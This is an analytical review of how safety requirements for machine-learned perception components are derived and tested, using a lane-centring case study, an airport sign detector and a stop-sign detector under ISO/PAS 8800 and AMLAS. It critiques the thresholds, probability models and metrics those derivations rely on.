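SMIRK's thresholds were not linked to a tolerable collision rate. In their case study of a car that must stay in its lane, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues start from such a rate and derive figures that a developer can test a model against. They record a reason for each step, so an outsider can recompute much of the derivation, but several of the steps are weak.

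Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The car in the case study is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway. The case study excludes overtaking and other manoeuvres. A learned model detects the lane markings in each camera image. A tracker uses successive detections to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. If the markings disappear for a moment, the tracker extrapolates from earlier images.

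### From the lane to the camera frame

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | A lateral error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolation for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889 |
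| Model | Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared error of correct detections below "0.66 m" |

The vehicle may fail at most once in 100 million hours. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues allocate 47% of that allowance to perception, based on published failure rates for components of autonomous vehicles. The case study later uses 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour for the detector alone, about an eighth of perception's share.

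The 0.66 metres come from the geometry of the lane. A centred car has 0.95 metres on each side, so a perception error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres for everything else, including the controller's inaccuracy. This division seems reasonable, although the case study does not show the calculation.

The case study converts the limit of 0.94 seconds into a limit of 94 consecutive frames, which implies a camera running at 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers 44 metres.

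The perception requirement limits how long a large error may last but not how large it may be. An estimate wrong by 2 metres for 1.4 seconds would comply. A car needs a steady sideways acceleration of only 0.93 m/s² to cross the 0.95 metres to the marking in 1.43 seconds. Meeting the vehicle-level requirement therefore also depends on how quickly the controller follows a sudden jump in the estimate. The surrounding system needs a requirement for this, but the published chain follows only perception and does not contain one.

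### A template for components that are sometimes wrong

Engineers often write requirements from a template. *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (2009) presents a widely used one, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce developed while analysing airworthiness rules for a jet-engine control system. An EARS requirement specifies a state or a trigger, the system, and the system's response. An example is "While the aircraft is on the ground, when the crew commands reverse thrust, the control system shall enable the thrust reversers." Once someone has defined "on the ground", a test of this requirement either passes or fails.

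Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues try the same format on the lane detector, requiring it to output the detected lane positions to the tracker when lane markings are visible. A detector that placed every marking a metre too far to the left would comply, because it would still output the positions it had detected. If the requirement were to output correct positions instead, the detector would fail it at the first error.

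Their own template extends the one in FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements precisely enough for formal analysis. FRET assumes that components are deterministic. The extended template contains the seven parts that a testable requirement needs, with the window labelled "input number". The entries below combine figures from the case study for illustration.

| Element | Lane detector |
|---|---|
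| Context | Highway in sunshine |
| Condition | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | Lateral error of the detected markings |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | At most 0.66 m |
| Input number | No more than 143 consecutive frames above the threshold |
| Probability of failure | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | Left to later work |

The last element is still unclear. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues describe it as when the condition must hold, such as always or at least 90% of the time. They add that it reflects uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. A share of operating time is different from the statistical confidence of a test, and a tester who confused the two could accept a model on far too little data.

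*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) compares other formats: natural language, user stories, diagrams, formal methods and the use of data as requirements. It also proposes its own table. Unlike these, the York template reserves a place for the window and the failure probability, so readers can see when either is missing.

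### What the detector must do, and what the model must score

The case study separates requirements on the component, which describe the function it must deliver, from requirements on the model, which a developer can build to and verify. Here the component is only the lane detection module, but the two sets of requirements still look quite different.

The component has four requirements. The first carries over the 0.66-metre tolerance for the left and right markings. The second sets a minimum length of 30 centimetres to exclude road debris and worn fragments of paint. The authors expect to refine this length through tests. The third requires reliable detection of the markings that matter for safety. The fourth allows fewer than 94 consecutive images without a detection.

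That last limit counts false negatives and true negatives together. If a stretch of road has no markings, the detector is right to report none, but the tracker still has nothing to work with. At 31 m/s, 94 frames correspond to 29 metres of road, so no model could meet the limit on a 50-metre unmarked stretch. Such stretches have to be dealt with through the operational design domain or by handing over to the driver. York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) provides for such cases. It requires developers to justify the translation into requirements on the model and to return anything that those requirements do not fully specify to the system safety process.

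Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues also distinguish errors by their effect on steering. The detector may report a marking that does not exist, miss one, or place one too close or too far away. They consider placing a marking too far away less critical than the other three errors and want weights based on criticality to guide the thresholds, but the resulting accuracy requirement weights all errors equally.

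A larger loss occurs in the wording. The first model requirement is, in effect, that the classification accuracy of lane detection shall not be less than 0.889. It has a metric, a relation and a threshold, and the partial operational domain described below supplies a context. It no longer includes the input number, the probability of failure or the confidence, the elements that the template was extended to include, even though testers work at this level.

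### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The component's accuracy threshold comes from a calculation about runs of errors. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues treat two kinds of error separately. The first kind, systematic failures, is caused by particular inputs, blind spots or gaps in the data, and can be certain to persist until somebody fixes it. Because these failures can't be described by a probability, developers must eliminate them, and the team must go back through the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation. Taken literally, this rule would stop most projects at the first wrong test image, because a network that has stopped learning gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input.

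For semi-systematic failures, which persist because successive images resemble each other, they use what they call a conservative exponential growth model. The first frame fails with probability *p*, and each later frame is 5% more likely to fail than the one before. The probability that all 143 frames fail must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The published result, *p* < 0.027, follows if one multiplies the 143 probabilities:

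*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = *p*¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The other figures in this subsection are recomputations and do not appear in the case study.

The formula breaks down partway through the window. Starting from 0.027, the failure probability passes 1 after about 75 frames, and for the last frame it is about 28. A probability cannot exceed 1. If one caps it there, the bound loosens considerably:

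| Assumption about successive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% growth without a cap, as published | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| 5% growth, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Independent frames | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The last row shows why assuming independent errors is dangerous here. Under that assumption, a detector that was wrong in 86% of frames would meet the target, because 143 errors in a row would be so unlikely.

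The growth model is also too optimistic at the start of the window. It puts the probability of an error at 2.7% in the first frame and, if that error occurs, at only 2.8% in the next. But successive images are only 31 centimetres of road apart, so a detector that has just failed will probably fail again. A simple alternative is to assume that each error continues into the next frame with a fixed probability *r*. The probability that the detector fails in all 143 frames of a given window is then *p* × *r*¹⁴², and a run of errors lasts 1 / (1 − *r*) frames on average.

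| Average duration of an error | Error rate of 2.7% per frame | Error rate of 11.1% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames (0.05 s) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 frames (0.1 s) | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 frames (0.2 s) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Making errors four times as frequent raises the risk about fourfold, but doubling their average duration from 10 to 20 frames raises it about two thousandfold. The duration of errors affects risk far more than accuracy does, yet none of the model requirements limits duration. Real errors will not follow this simple model, so a developer would have to measure how long they last in recorded drives. The case study gives no data to support its growth factor of 5%.

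### From 0.973 to 0.889

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the requirement is only 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues say they balanced the derived figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" and selected a practical lower bound that supports the safety target. They do not specify the mitigations or results. The 143-frame window already accounts for the system's tolerance of short errors, so any further credit for the tracker would need a separate justification. The mention of validation results may mean that an existing model's performance influenced the threshold, as with SMIRK's 93%.

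Inserting the chosen error rate of 0.111 into the published formula gives about 10⁷⁸, which shows only that the formula does not produce probabilities. With the cap, 0.111 is well within the permitted error rate of 0.24. The chosen threshold is therefore consistent with the corrected calculation but not with the published one. This gives little reassurance, because both calculations take little account of how long errors last.

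A separate problem is that the growth model limits the probability of failure in one window of 143 frames, whereas the requirement above it sets a limit per hour. An hour at 100 frames a second contains 2,517 such windows end to end. If each fails independently with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hourly probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times perception's entire allowance. A run of errors can also begin at any of the 360,000 frames in the hour, which makes the discrepancy larger. This step is easy to repair by dividing the target by 2,517, which lowers the capped bound from 0.24 to 0.19. The chosen accuracy still satisfies that bound.

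A threshold on average accuracy over all frames, however high, cannot ensure that the model meets the perception requirement. A model with an accuracy of 0.889 makes almost 40,000 errors an hour at this frame rate. These might do no harm if they were spread out, but in runs of 144 consecutive errors they would violate the perception requirement up to 277 times an hour. Even at an accuracy of 0.973, there could be 67 violations an hour.

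Still, accuracy has the advantage that a developer can measure it in an afternoon. Testers would need about 640 million hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour directly with 95% confidence. A measurable requirement therefore has to link test results to the failure rate, and one on runs of errors would do so better than one on averages.

### Recall, precision and position

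The thresholds for recall (the share of real markings the model finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct) come from two limits. False negatives and false positives together may make up at most 2.7% of frames. Frames in which the model detects no marking, correctly or not, may make up at most 79.8%. The second limit equals the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it assumes that frames are independent. Under the growth model used for the first, the second limit would be about 8%.

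Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues report that they explored the combinations of errors that satisfy both limits and computed a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995. The limits alone would permit a recall as low as 0.88 or a precision as low as 0.87, so the published thresholds must include a further choice. A stricter threshold for precision makes sense for lane centring, since the tracker can compensate for a missing marking for a while, but a false detection shifts the estimated centre of the lane.

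The pair also does not guarantee the 2.7% it was derived from. On a highway where every image contains markings, a model with exactly these scores would have an accuracy of about 0.906, which meets the selected 0.889 but not the derived 0.973.

The position requirement limits the mean squared error of correct detections to less than 0.66 metres, but a mean squared error should be in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, a constant error of 0.81 metres would pass, even though perception may not have an error that large for more than 143 frames. If the limit is meant for the root mean squared error, which is in metres, a model that placed markings 2 metres off in a tenth of all frames and perfectly in the rest would still pass, with a root mean squared error of 0.63 metres.

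The stated reason for squaring the error is to penalise large deviations, but averaging can hide them if they are brief. Ten seconds with an error of 2 metres in an otherwise perfect hour give a mean squared error of only 0.011 square metres, even though they contain 1,000 consecutive frames, seven times the permitted run. The component template already has the criteria needed, a threshold of 0.66 metres and a limit on consecutive frames above it.

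### The same step in an aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) takes the same step for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign, and includes the whole calculation. A fault tree allows the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because an average flight passes two signs, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the detector reports it in at least 6, so the system fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more.

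If misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives a maximum miss rate of 12.4% per image. Pai chooses 10%, which corresponds to a recall of 0.9 and makes the probability of missing the sign 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the fault tree allows. Recomputing the binomial sum reproduces both the maximum miss rate and this probability.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for verifying them, and demands verification on data with realistic dependence. Suppose, for example, that a detector misses 1% of signs in all 12 images, perhaps because of glare, and misses 9.1% of the images of the other signs. Its recall is 0.9, but the system fails to confirm 1% of signs, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

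This detector would pass a test of recall but fail Pai's list of requirements, because the list still includes the original limit per taxi operation alongside the recall requirement. About 15,000 independent encounters without a failure would demonstrate that limit with 95% confidence. The York chain also has a component-level requirement on runs of frames, but its hourly limit is far too small to demonstrate this way. Pai's limit is much looser because the pilot remains the primary safeguard and a failure of the alert counts as minor.

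### Robustness as coverage of conditions

The York requirements on the vehicle and on perception hold throughout the operational design domain, but Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues derive the model's thresholds for only one partial operational domain (POD), which they label POD0. A POD is a subset of the operational design domain that describes a particular operating situation, such as a highway in sunshine. AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues instead define robustness as continuing to meet the performance requirements while conditions vary, so a requirement consists of a set of thresholds and a list of the PODs in which they apply.

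Engineers arrange the conditions in a tree. They start from POD0, change one or more attributes that affect the model, for example from sun to rain, and merge the result with what they already have. They continue until the PODs together cover everything relevant in the operational design domain. They tag attributes they judge irrelevant and keep them in the record, so a reviewer can see that somebody considered them.

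It can be hard to decide which attributes are relevant. The case study gives ambient temperature as an attribute that may not affect lane detection. A companion paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), lists extreme temperature among the factors that degrade a camera. Both can be right, because heat may add noise to the image without changing the lane markings.

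The companion paper applies the idea to camera faults. It sorts them into five groups, gives each fault a few discrete states, such as a normal, low or high degree of lens scratching, and lists the possible combinations within each group:

| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between parts | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched or dirty lens | 108 |
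| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| System interaction | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each combination becomes a POD with its own requirement, giving 252 PODs. They cover every combination within each group but none across groups, so a scratched lens in low light is missing. Combining all five groups would produce about 81 million PODs, and a method for prioritising the most critical ones is planned. Because this is a position paper, the expert judgements behind the states are also illustrative.

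Good performance in clear weather does not show that a detector will perform well in rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this on detectors that find cars in laser scans. The detectors discard their most uncertain detections, and the performance target limits the average share of wrong detections among the rest. Patel and Jung selected the uncertainty threshold under one condition and applied it unchanged under another. When they treated individual frames as independent, they found that at some limits the target no longer held when conditions changed from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain.

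However, frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two public datasets held enough sequences to show that any target was met, and they could no longer show statistically that any target was missed. Counting sequences instead of frames thus changed the result for the same recordings from "not met" to "not determined". This makes data collection for PODs expensive, because every condition needs its own independent drives.

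PODs also do not state how often each condition occurs, but a limit per hour over the whole operational design domain requires these frequencies. Salay and colleagues include them in their template. They multiply the rate of a dangerous error pattern under each perception condition by how often that condition occurs and add the results. A model may then perform worse in heavy rain if heavy rain is rare enough that the total stays within the limit. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues could add such frequencies to their tree without changing its structure.

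### What the recorded reasons make possible

A table in the case study links each requirement to the one above it and to the paragraph that justifies it. The justifications are brief. The paper leaves the full technical derivations, the general method and the treatment of confidence to later papers, citing lack of space. As of October 2026, those papers do not seem to have appeared.

Even so, the table lets a reviewer find the growth factor, see that the probability exceeds 1, and ask for the validation results that supposedly justify the lower threshold. With just a link from "accuracy of at least 0.889" to "stay in the lane", the reviewer could only accept or distrust the number. The error in the position requirement affects one link, which the engineers can replace without changing how the hourly risk is divided.

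Recording the reasons also helps when the system changes. If the manufacturer fits a camera that takes 30 frames a second, 143 frames last 4.8 seconds instead of 1.43. Anyone who reads the justification will see that the number depends on time and recalculate it. The 5% growth per frame would also need revising, because successive images would be further apart in time.

The aircraft example includes such a correction. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution to derive a permitted miss rate of 19% per image, with 5 detections out of 12 needed to confirm a sign. Because they had published their assumptions, Pai could object to the distribution, correct part of the fault tree and derive the requirement again. With the binomial distribution, their values give a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

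A better link for lane centring would keep the limit on the run of frames. *The Missing Link*, which sets out Salay and colleagues' template, does this with hazardous misperception patterns, sequences of errors that cause dangerous behaviour in a specified driving situation. It splits the claim about crashes into claims about how often the situation occurs, how often the pattern occurs in it and how often a crash follows, together with a claim that the patterns cover every dangerous sequence. Each split is a mathematical step, so only the lowest-level claims depend on test results.

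*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. For lane centring, the corresponding pattern would be a lateral error above 0.66 metres for 144 frames, with a limit on its rate in each POD. Testers could count shorter runs in recorded drives and use them to estimate how quickly runs become rarer as they get longer. The estimate would be uncertain, but it would be about the event that takes the car out of its lane.

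## Stop-sign detection under ISO/PAS 8800: acceptance criteria for the model and its data

The lane-centring requirements cover the model but not its training data. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, extends a derivation to the data and the final tests. BSI, the British national standards body, published the use case to illustrate the new standard. It describes a learned detector that finds traffic signs in a self-driving car's camera images, draws a box around each and assigns it a class. A tracker combines these results with other information, and a decision component determines whether the car must stop.

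### What the standard requires of each link

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 allows a refined AI safety requirement to trace either to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to something, such as fog, that causes or triggers a functional insufficiency. In both cases developers must also justify that the requirement is reasonable, meaning that it ensures the requirement above it is met, or that it prevents or mitigates the insufficiency. This is close to the satisfaction argument that Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend. "Reasonable" is a modest standard, so the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

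Data requirements must trace to the AI safety requirements in the same way, and every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria. Developers must also tell the vehicle-level team if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of its input space. That team can then restrict where the car operates.

The rules also apply outside perception. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies them to a battery charge estimator, alongside ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. ISO/PAS 8800 gives projects less help with choosing the numbers, since its subclause on metrics and threshold design is about a page long.

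### The same detector in AMLAS

The stop-sign detector is also the worked example in the journal version of York's AMLAS method. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the same thresholds and take the example through six stages:

| AMLAS stage | Work on the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Three safety requirements on the detector |
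| Requirements | A minimum score for the model and the conditions in which it must hold |
| Data | Five data requirements and three separate datasets |
| Learning | Many candidate models and a choice among them |
| Verification | Tests on data that the developers have not used |
| Deployment | A repeat of the tests on the car's own hardware |

Each AMLAS stage has a template for part of the safety case, which developers fill in with their own evidence. Hawkins follows the first five stages and builds his safety argument in five fragments, one for each stage. The use case shows that AMLAS fits the standard's life cycle, but it does not test either independently, because Hawkins is an author of both accounts.

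Deploying the network in the car may require a smaller software library that stores its weights at lower precision, which can degrade the model. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the car's hardware and check the results against the three original safety requirements.

### Three requirements on the detector

The derivation starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting this limit by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing the limit by the number of signs on those 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision component determine how many frames must contain a detection, and braking determines how far from the sign the detections must begin.

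Neither account provides figures for these steps. Both go straight to the results:

- **SR1:** The detector must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the detector must not report one, with a limit of 99% or 1% per frame depending on how one reads the sentence.
- **SR3:** The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true position.

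The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is not from the use case and uses invented inputs. Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one of them, or 0.5%. If testers pool the frames from all approaches, a detector can reach 95% by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. It would then miss ten signs per 1,000 miles, ten times the permitted number.

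If the 95% applies to each sign separately, the requirement is much stronger. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames a second. The detector may miss at most eight of those frames, so no sign could go entirely undetected. SR1 does not specify which calculation to use, although only the per-sign calculation is likely to protect people at a junction.

Pooling also gives more weight to slow traffic. Suppose the detector finds a sign in only half of the 173 frames as the car approaches, but the car then waits in a queue for a minute with the sign in plain view. If the detector finds the sign in all 1,800 extra frames, the share of correct frames rises to almost 96%. In Hawkins, the image pre-processing can also reject frames that are too dark or too noisy, and SR1 does not specify whether a rejected frame counts as a miss.

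SR2 is ambiguous in the BSI version, where the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The 99% could apply to "not detect", which would keep false detections below 1% of frames, or to "detect", which would allow a component that detected a stop sign in 98% of frames that contain none. Paterson and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false stop sign to be less than 1% in each frame.

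At 30 frames a second, even 1% permits 18 false detections a minute, or 1,080 an hour. These may do no harm if they are isolated and the decision component waits for several detections in a row. But the detector will probably misidentify something that resembles a stop sign, such as a red advertising board, in many successive frames. One per cent of an hour is 36 seconds, so the detector could meet SR2 and still misidentify twelve boards an hour for three seconds each, and the car could brake for all of them.

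### One score for three requirements

Hawkins combines the three safety requirements into one score because developers need criteria they can apply to a model. The first model requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs.

To calculate average precision, a tester ranks all the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. As in SMIRK's tests, a box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. After each box, the tester calculates the precision and recall so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and is at most 1. *EPSM* (2025) defines average precision for one type of object and mean average precision as the mean over all types.

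This score includes something of each safety requirement. Misses lower the recall, false detections lower the precision, and badly placed boxes count as errors. But detectors with very different behaviour can all meet MLR1, as these invented examples show:

| Detector | Average precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of signs without a false report, never finds the rest | 0.90 | At most 90% | Cannot reach 95% at any confidence threshold |
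| Finds 98% of signs, with 8% false reports throughout the ranking | 0.90 | Up to 98% | Can reach 95%, but one report in twelve is false |
| Could find 97% of signs without a false report, but runs with a very high threshold | 0.97 | 70% in use | Fails in the car despite the best score |

Precision cannot exceed 1, so average precision cannot exceed the detector's highest recall. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees a recall of only 90%, and only at the lowest confidence threshold. A score of 0.95 would show that the detector can reach 95% recall on the test images, but the car might use a higher threshold, at which recall is below 95%.

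MLR1 must also apply to stop signs alone, as its wording suggests. If the score were averaged over the 43 sign classes in the use case's dataset, a detector that never found a stop sign but was perfect on the other 42 classes would get 0.98.

The precision measured for MLR1 also depends on the mix of test images. A detector that finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of empty frames has a precision of 99% if half the frames contain a sign, but only 49% if one in a hundred does, which is closer to ordinary driving. The detector's precision could therefore reach 0.90 or fall short depending on how many empty images the testers include, which MLR1 does not specify.

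Position is the hardest of the three to convert, because a box is an area in an image, while SR3 is in metres. Suppose a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide. If the predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways until the IoU falls to 0.5, the error at the sign is only 0.25 metres, well within the limit. If the box is instead centred correctly but 10% too small in both directions, the IoU is 0.81, but a car that estimates distance from the size of the box places a sign 80 metres away at 89 metres. Keeping that error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. A map or a second sensor could supply the distance instead, but SR3 would then apply to the surrounding system as well as the model.

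Hawkins warns that anyone who defines a composite metric must understand how it reflects the combination of the three measures, and he requires a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. For position, this means showing that an IoU that violates the mean average precision also violates the 1.2-metre limit. Paterson and colleagues describe the same check, but it runs in the wrong direction. Safety depends on the score rejecting every box that is more than 1.2 metres off, whereas the check would show that the score rejects only boxes that deserve rejection. The sideways shift and the undersized box show that neither property follows from the other.

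Paterson and colleagues also state that a single value is rarely enough as a performance threshold for safety, so developers must consider several metrics. They list how to define precise metrics as an open question. Their general account of AMLAS describes how to test a threshold before any model exists, by simulating a system that meets the requirements and observing what happens. For MLR1, an engineer could simulate the first detector in the table, which never finds a tenth of the signs, and count the junctions the car crosses without stopping.

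Other work has tried to improve the score itself. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights recall by how dangerous each object is, on the view that a safe detector should find dangerous objects even if it raises some false alarms. *Synthetica* (2024) gives more weight to precision because it concerns robots, which false positives endanger. The two papers rank the errors differently because their systems differ, so no fixed weighting is likely to suit both.

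Weighting objects by their relevance to safety can change a detector's score considerably. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a rural scene with two objects, one of them distant and irrelevant to safety. The detectors hardly ever found the distant object, so they scored much better on the safety metric than on recall, precision or mean average precision. For pedestrians, *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) instead defines a detection as safe if the box fully contains the labelled person, and corrects the boxes after detection rather than retraining the network until its score is perfect.

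A simpler solution for stop signs is to test the three safety requirements directly. Paterson and colleagues already do this in part. When several candidate models are good enough, they plot misses against false detections and choose the model with the best trade-off. Hawkins plots mean average precision at this step, but one number per model cannot show that trade-off. Mean average precision is still useful for comparing models during development.

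### Conditions and data

The second model requirement, MLR2, extends the score of 0.90 to a range of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. "Medium" fog is not defined in metres of visibility, so two testers could sort the same image into different levels.

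Hawkins then derives five data requirements and reports how the developers checked each of them:

| Requirement | Check | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| **DR1:** Images sufficiently represent those from the car's camera | The camera performs comparably and has the same resolution | Its mounting position, which Hawkins counts as part of the requirement |
| **DR2:** All signs are signs found on UK roads | Developers removed signs that exist only in Germany | UK signs that the German images lack |
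| **DR3:** Each box contains the entire sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers received training and reviewers checked random samples | The permitted share of wrong boxes |
| **DR4:** Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of images | Developers merged rare wildlife signs into one class and removed surplus speed-limit signs | Equal numbers for the signs within the merged class |
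| **DR5:** There are images of each viable combination of conditions | Developers counted images by condition and added synthetic ones for heavy rain | Whether each combination occurs |

The data consisted of about 52,000 images from German roads, or roughly 1,200 per class. The stop-sign class could include a real image of every viable combination only if at least 30% of the 1,728 combinations were non-viable. Paterson and colleagues expect the relevant features to be present for all classes, but acknowledge that this becomes difficult as the number of combinations grows. A minimum count for each condition separately is much easier to meet, but a dataset can meet it without containing any damaged sign in fog at night.

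DR4 is the most precise of the five and possibly the least relevant to stop signs. Removing surplus speed-limit signs does not obviously help a detector find stop signs, and an equal number may not be enough. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify such data criteria on safety grounds as an open question. The standard's traceability rule requires developers to provide that justification for their own project, but the use case provides it only in outline.

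The use case sets no requirements on training. Developers record their choices and reasons in a log instead. For example, they started from a network previously used in an autonomous truck because they judged the driving scenarios similar enough.

### How many signs a test needs

Neither the use case nor the AMLAS example sets a number of test signs or a confidence level. The formula for tests without failures supplies the missing figure. At 95% confidence, the requirements are:

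| Miss rate to demonstrate | Independent signs, no misses | Independent signs, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

At the invented density of 200 signs per 1,000 miles, a car must drive about 300 miles to pass 59 signs and 150,000 miles to pass 30,000, if it never passes the same sign twice.

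Each trial is one sign, not one frame, because errors tend to persist across the frames of a single approach. At 173 frames per approach, 10,000 frames without a miss come from only 58 signs, one short of the number needed to support a miss rate below 5%. If the frames were treated as independent trials, the same result would appear to support a miss rate below 0.03%.

This limit also applies to synthetic images. Adding ten levels of fog to one photograph produces ten images of the same sign. They can show how the detector responds to fog but not how it performs on other signs. Related images can also distort the internal test, for which the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class. If the dataset contains several photographs of the same sign and the split is random, the test set will include signs the model was trained on.

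Testing every combination of conditions takes many more signs than testing each condition. Every encounter has one level of each feature, so a well-planned test could include 59 encounters at every level with as few as 236 signs. Including 59 encounters for every combination would take 101,952 signs. Developers will therefore have to argue that some combinations matter more than others, or that results in one condition carry over to another.

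### Verification in haze

People other than the developers created the verification data. They added images at the extremes of each range and combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins does not want these data balanced, because their purpose is to find failures. This is sensible, but it means the average over the verification set does not estimate performance on the road.

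Fog was a particular concern because of the car's sensors. The developers used haze as a stand-in, increased it step by step and recorded the mean average precision. The selected model stayed at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues present the same plot and call it illustrative, so it is best treated as a demonstration of the method rather than a measurement.

The result satisfies MLR2 only if 0.5 exceeds the haze expected in normal operation, as Paterson and colleagues state. Somebody must therefore relate the artificial scale to real fog and to the level "high" in the list of conditions. If high fog corresponds to 0.7, the model fails and the standard's reporting rule applies. Hawkins explains that the developers can then improve the model or data, or renegotiate with the vehicle-level team so that the car need only operate up to a certain level of fog. If they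 renegotiate, the car also needs a way to recognise when the fog exceeds that level.

A second target for fog is that the detector should spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. The score of 0.90 cannot show that the detector meets this target, because neither account includes a measurement of how well people spot stop signs in fog.

For some networks, DeepCert, the tool behind the test, can also prove mathematically that the network will not misclassify any image in the verification set below a given haze level. The proof does not extend to other images. It also covers only the class of a sign, and Paterson and colleagues would use another method for the position of its box. Position can matter even when the class is right. They report that hospital use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a new hazard, where the system classified a case correctly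 but marked too little of the tissue.

### A second derivation under the same standard

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, from engineers at Qualcomm, derives requirements for a component that determines whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. The hazard is that the component mistakes a road beside a motorway for the motorway itself, and the driver accepts the car's offer to let go of the wheel.

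The derivation has six steps. It starts from the requirement that the car use diverse sensing to stay within its operational design domain. It then adds requirements from AI safety properties such as robustness, a safety analysis, known functional insufficiencies, and measures on board and in the cloud. The last step consolidates them into nine requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* presents these as a proof of concept and does not calculate the thresholds from the hazard.

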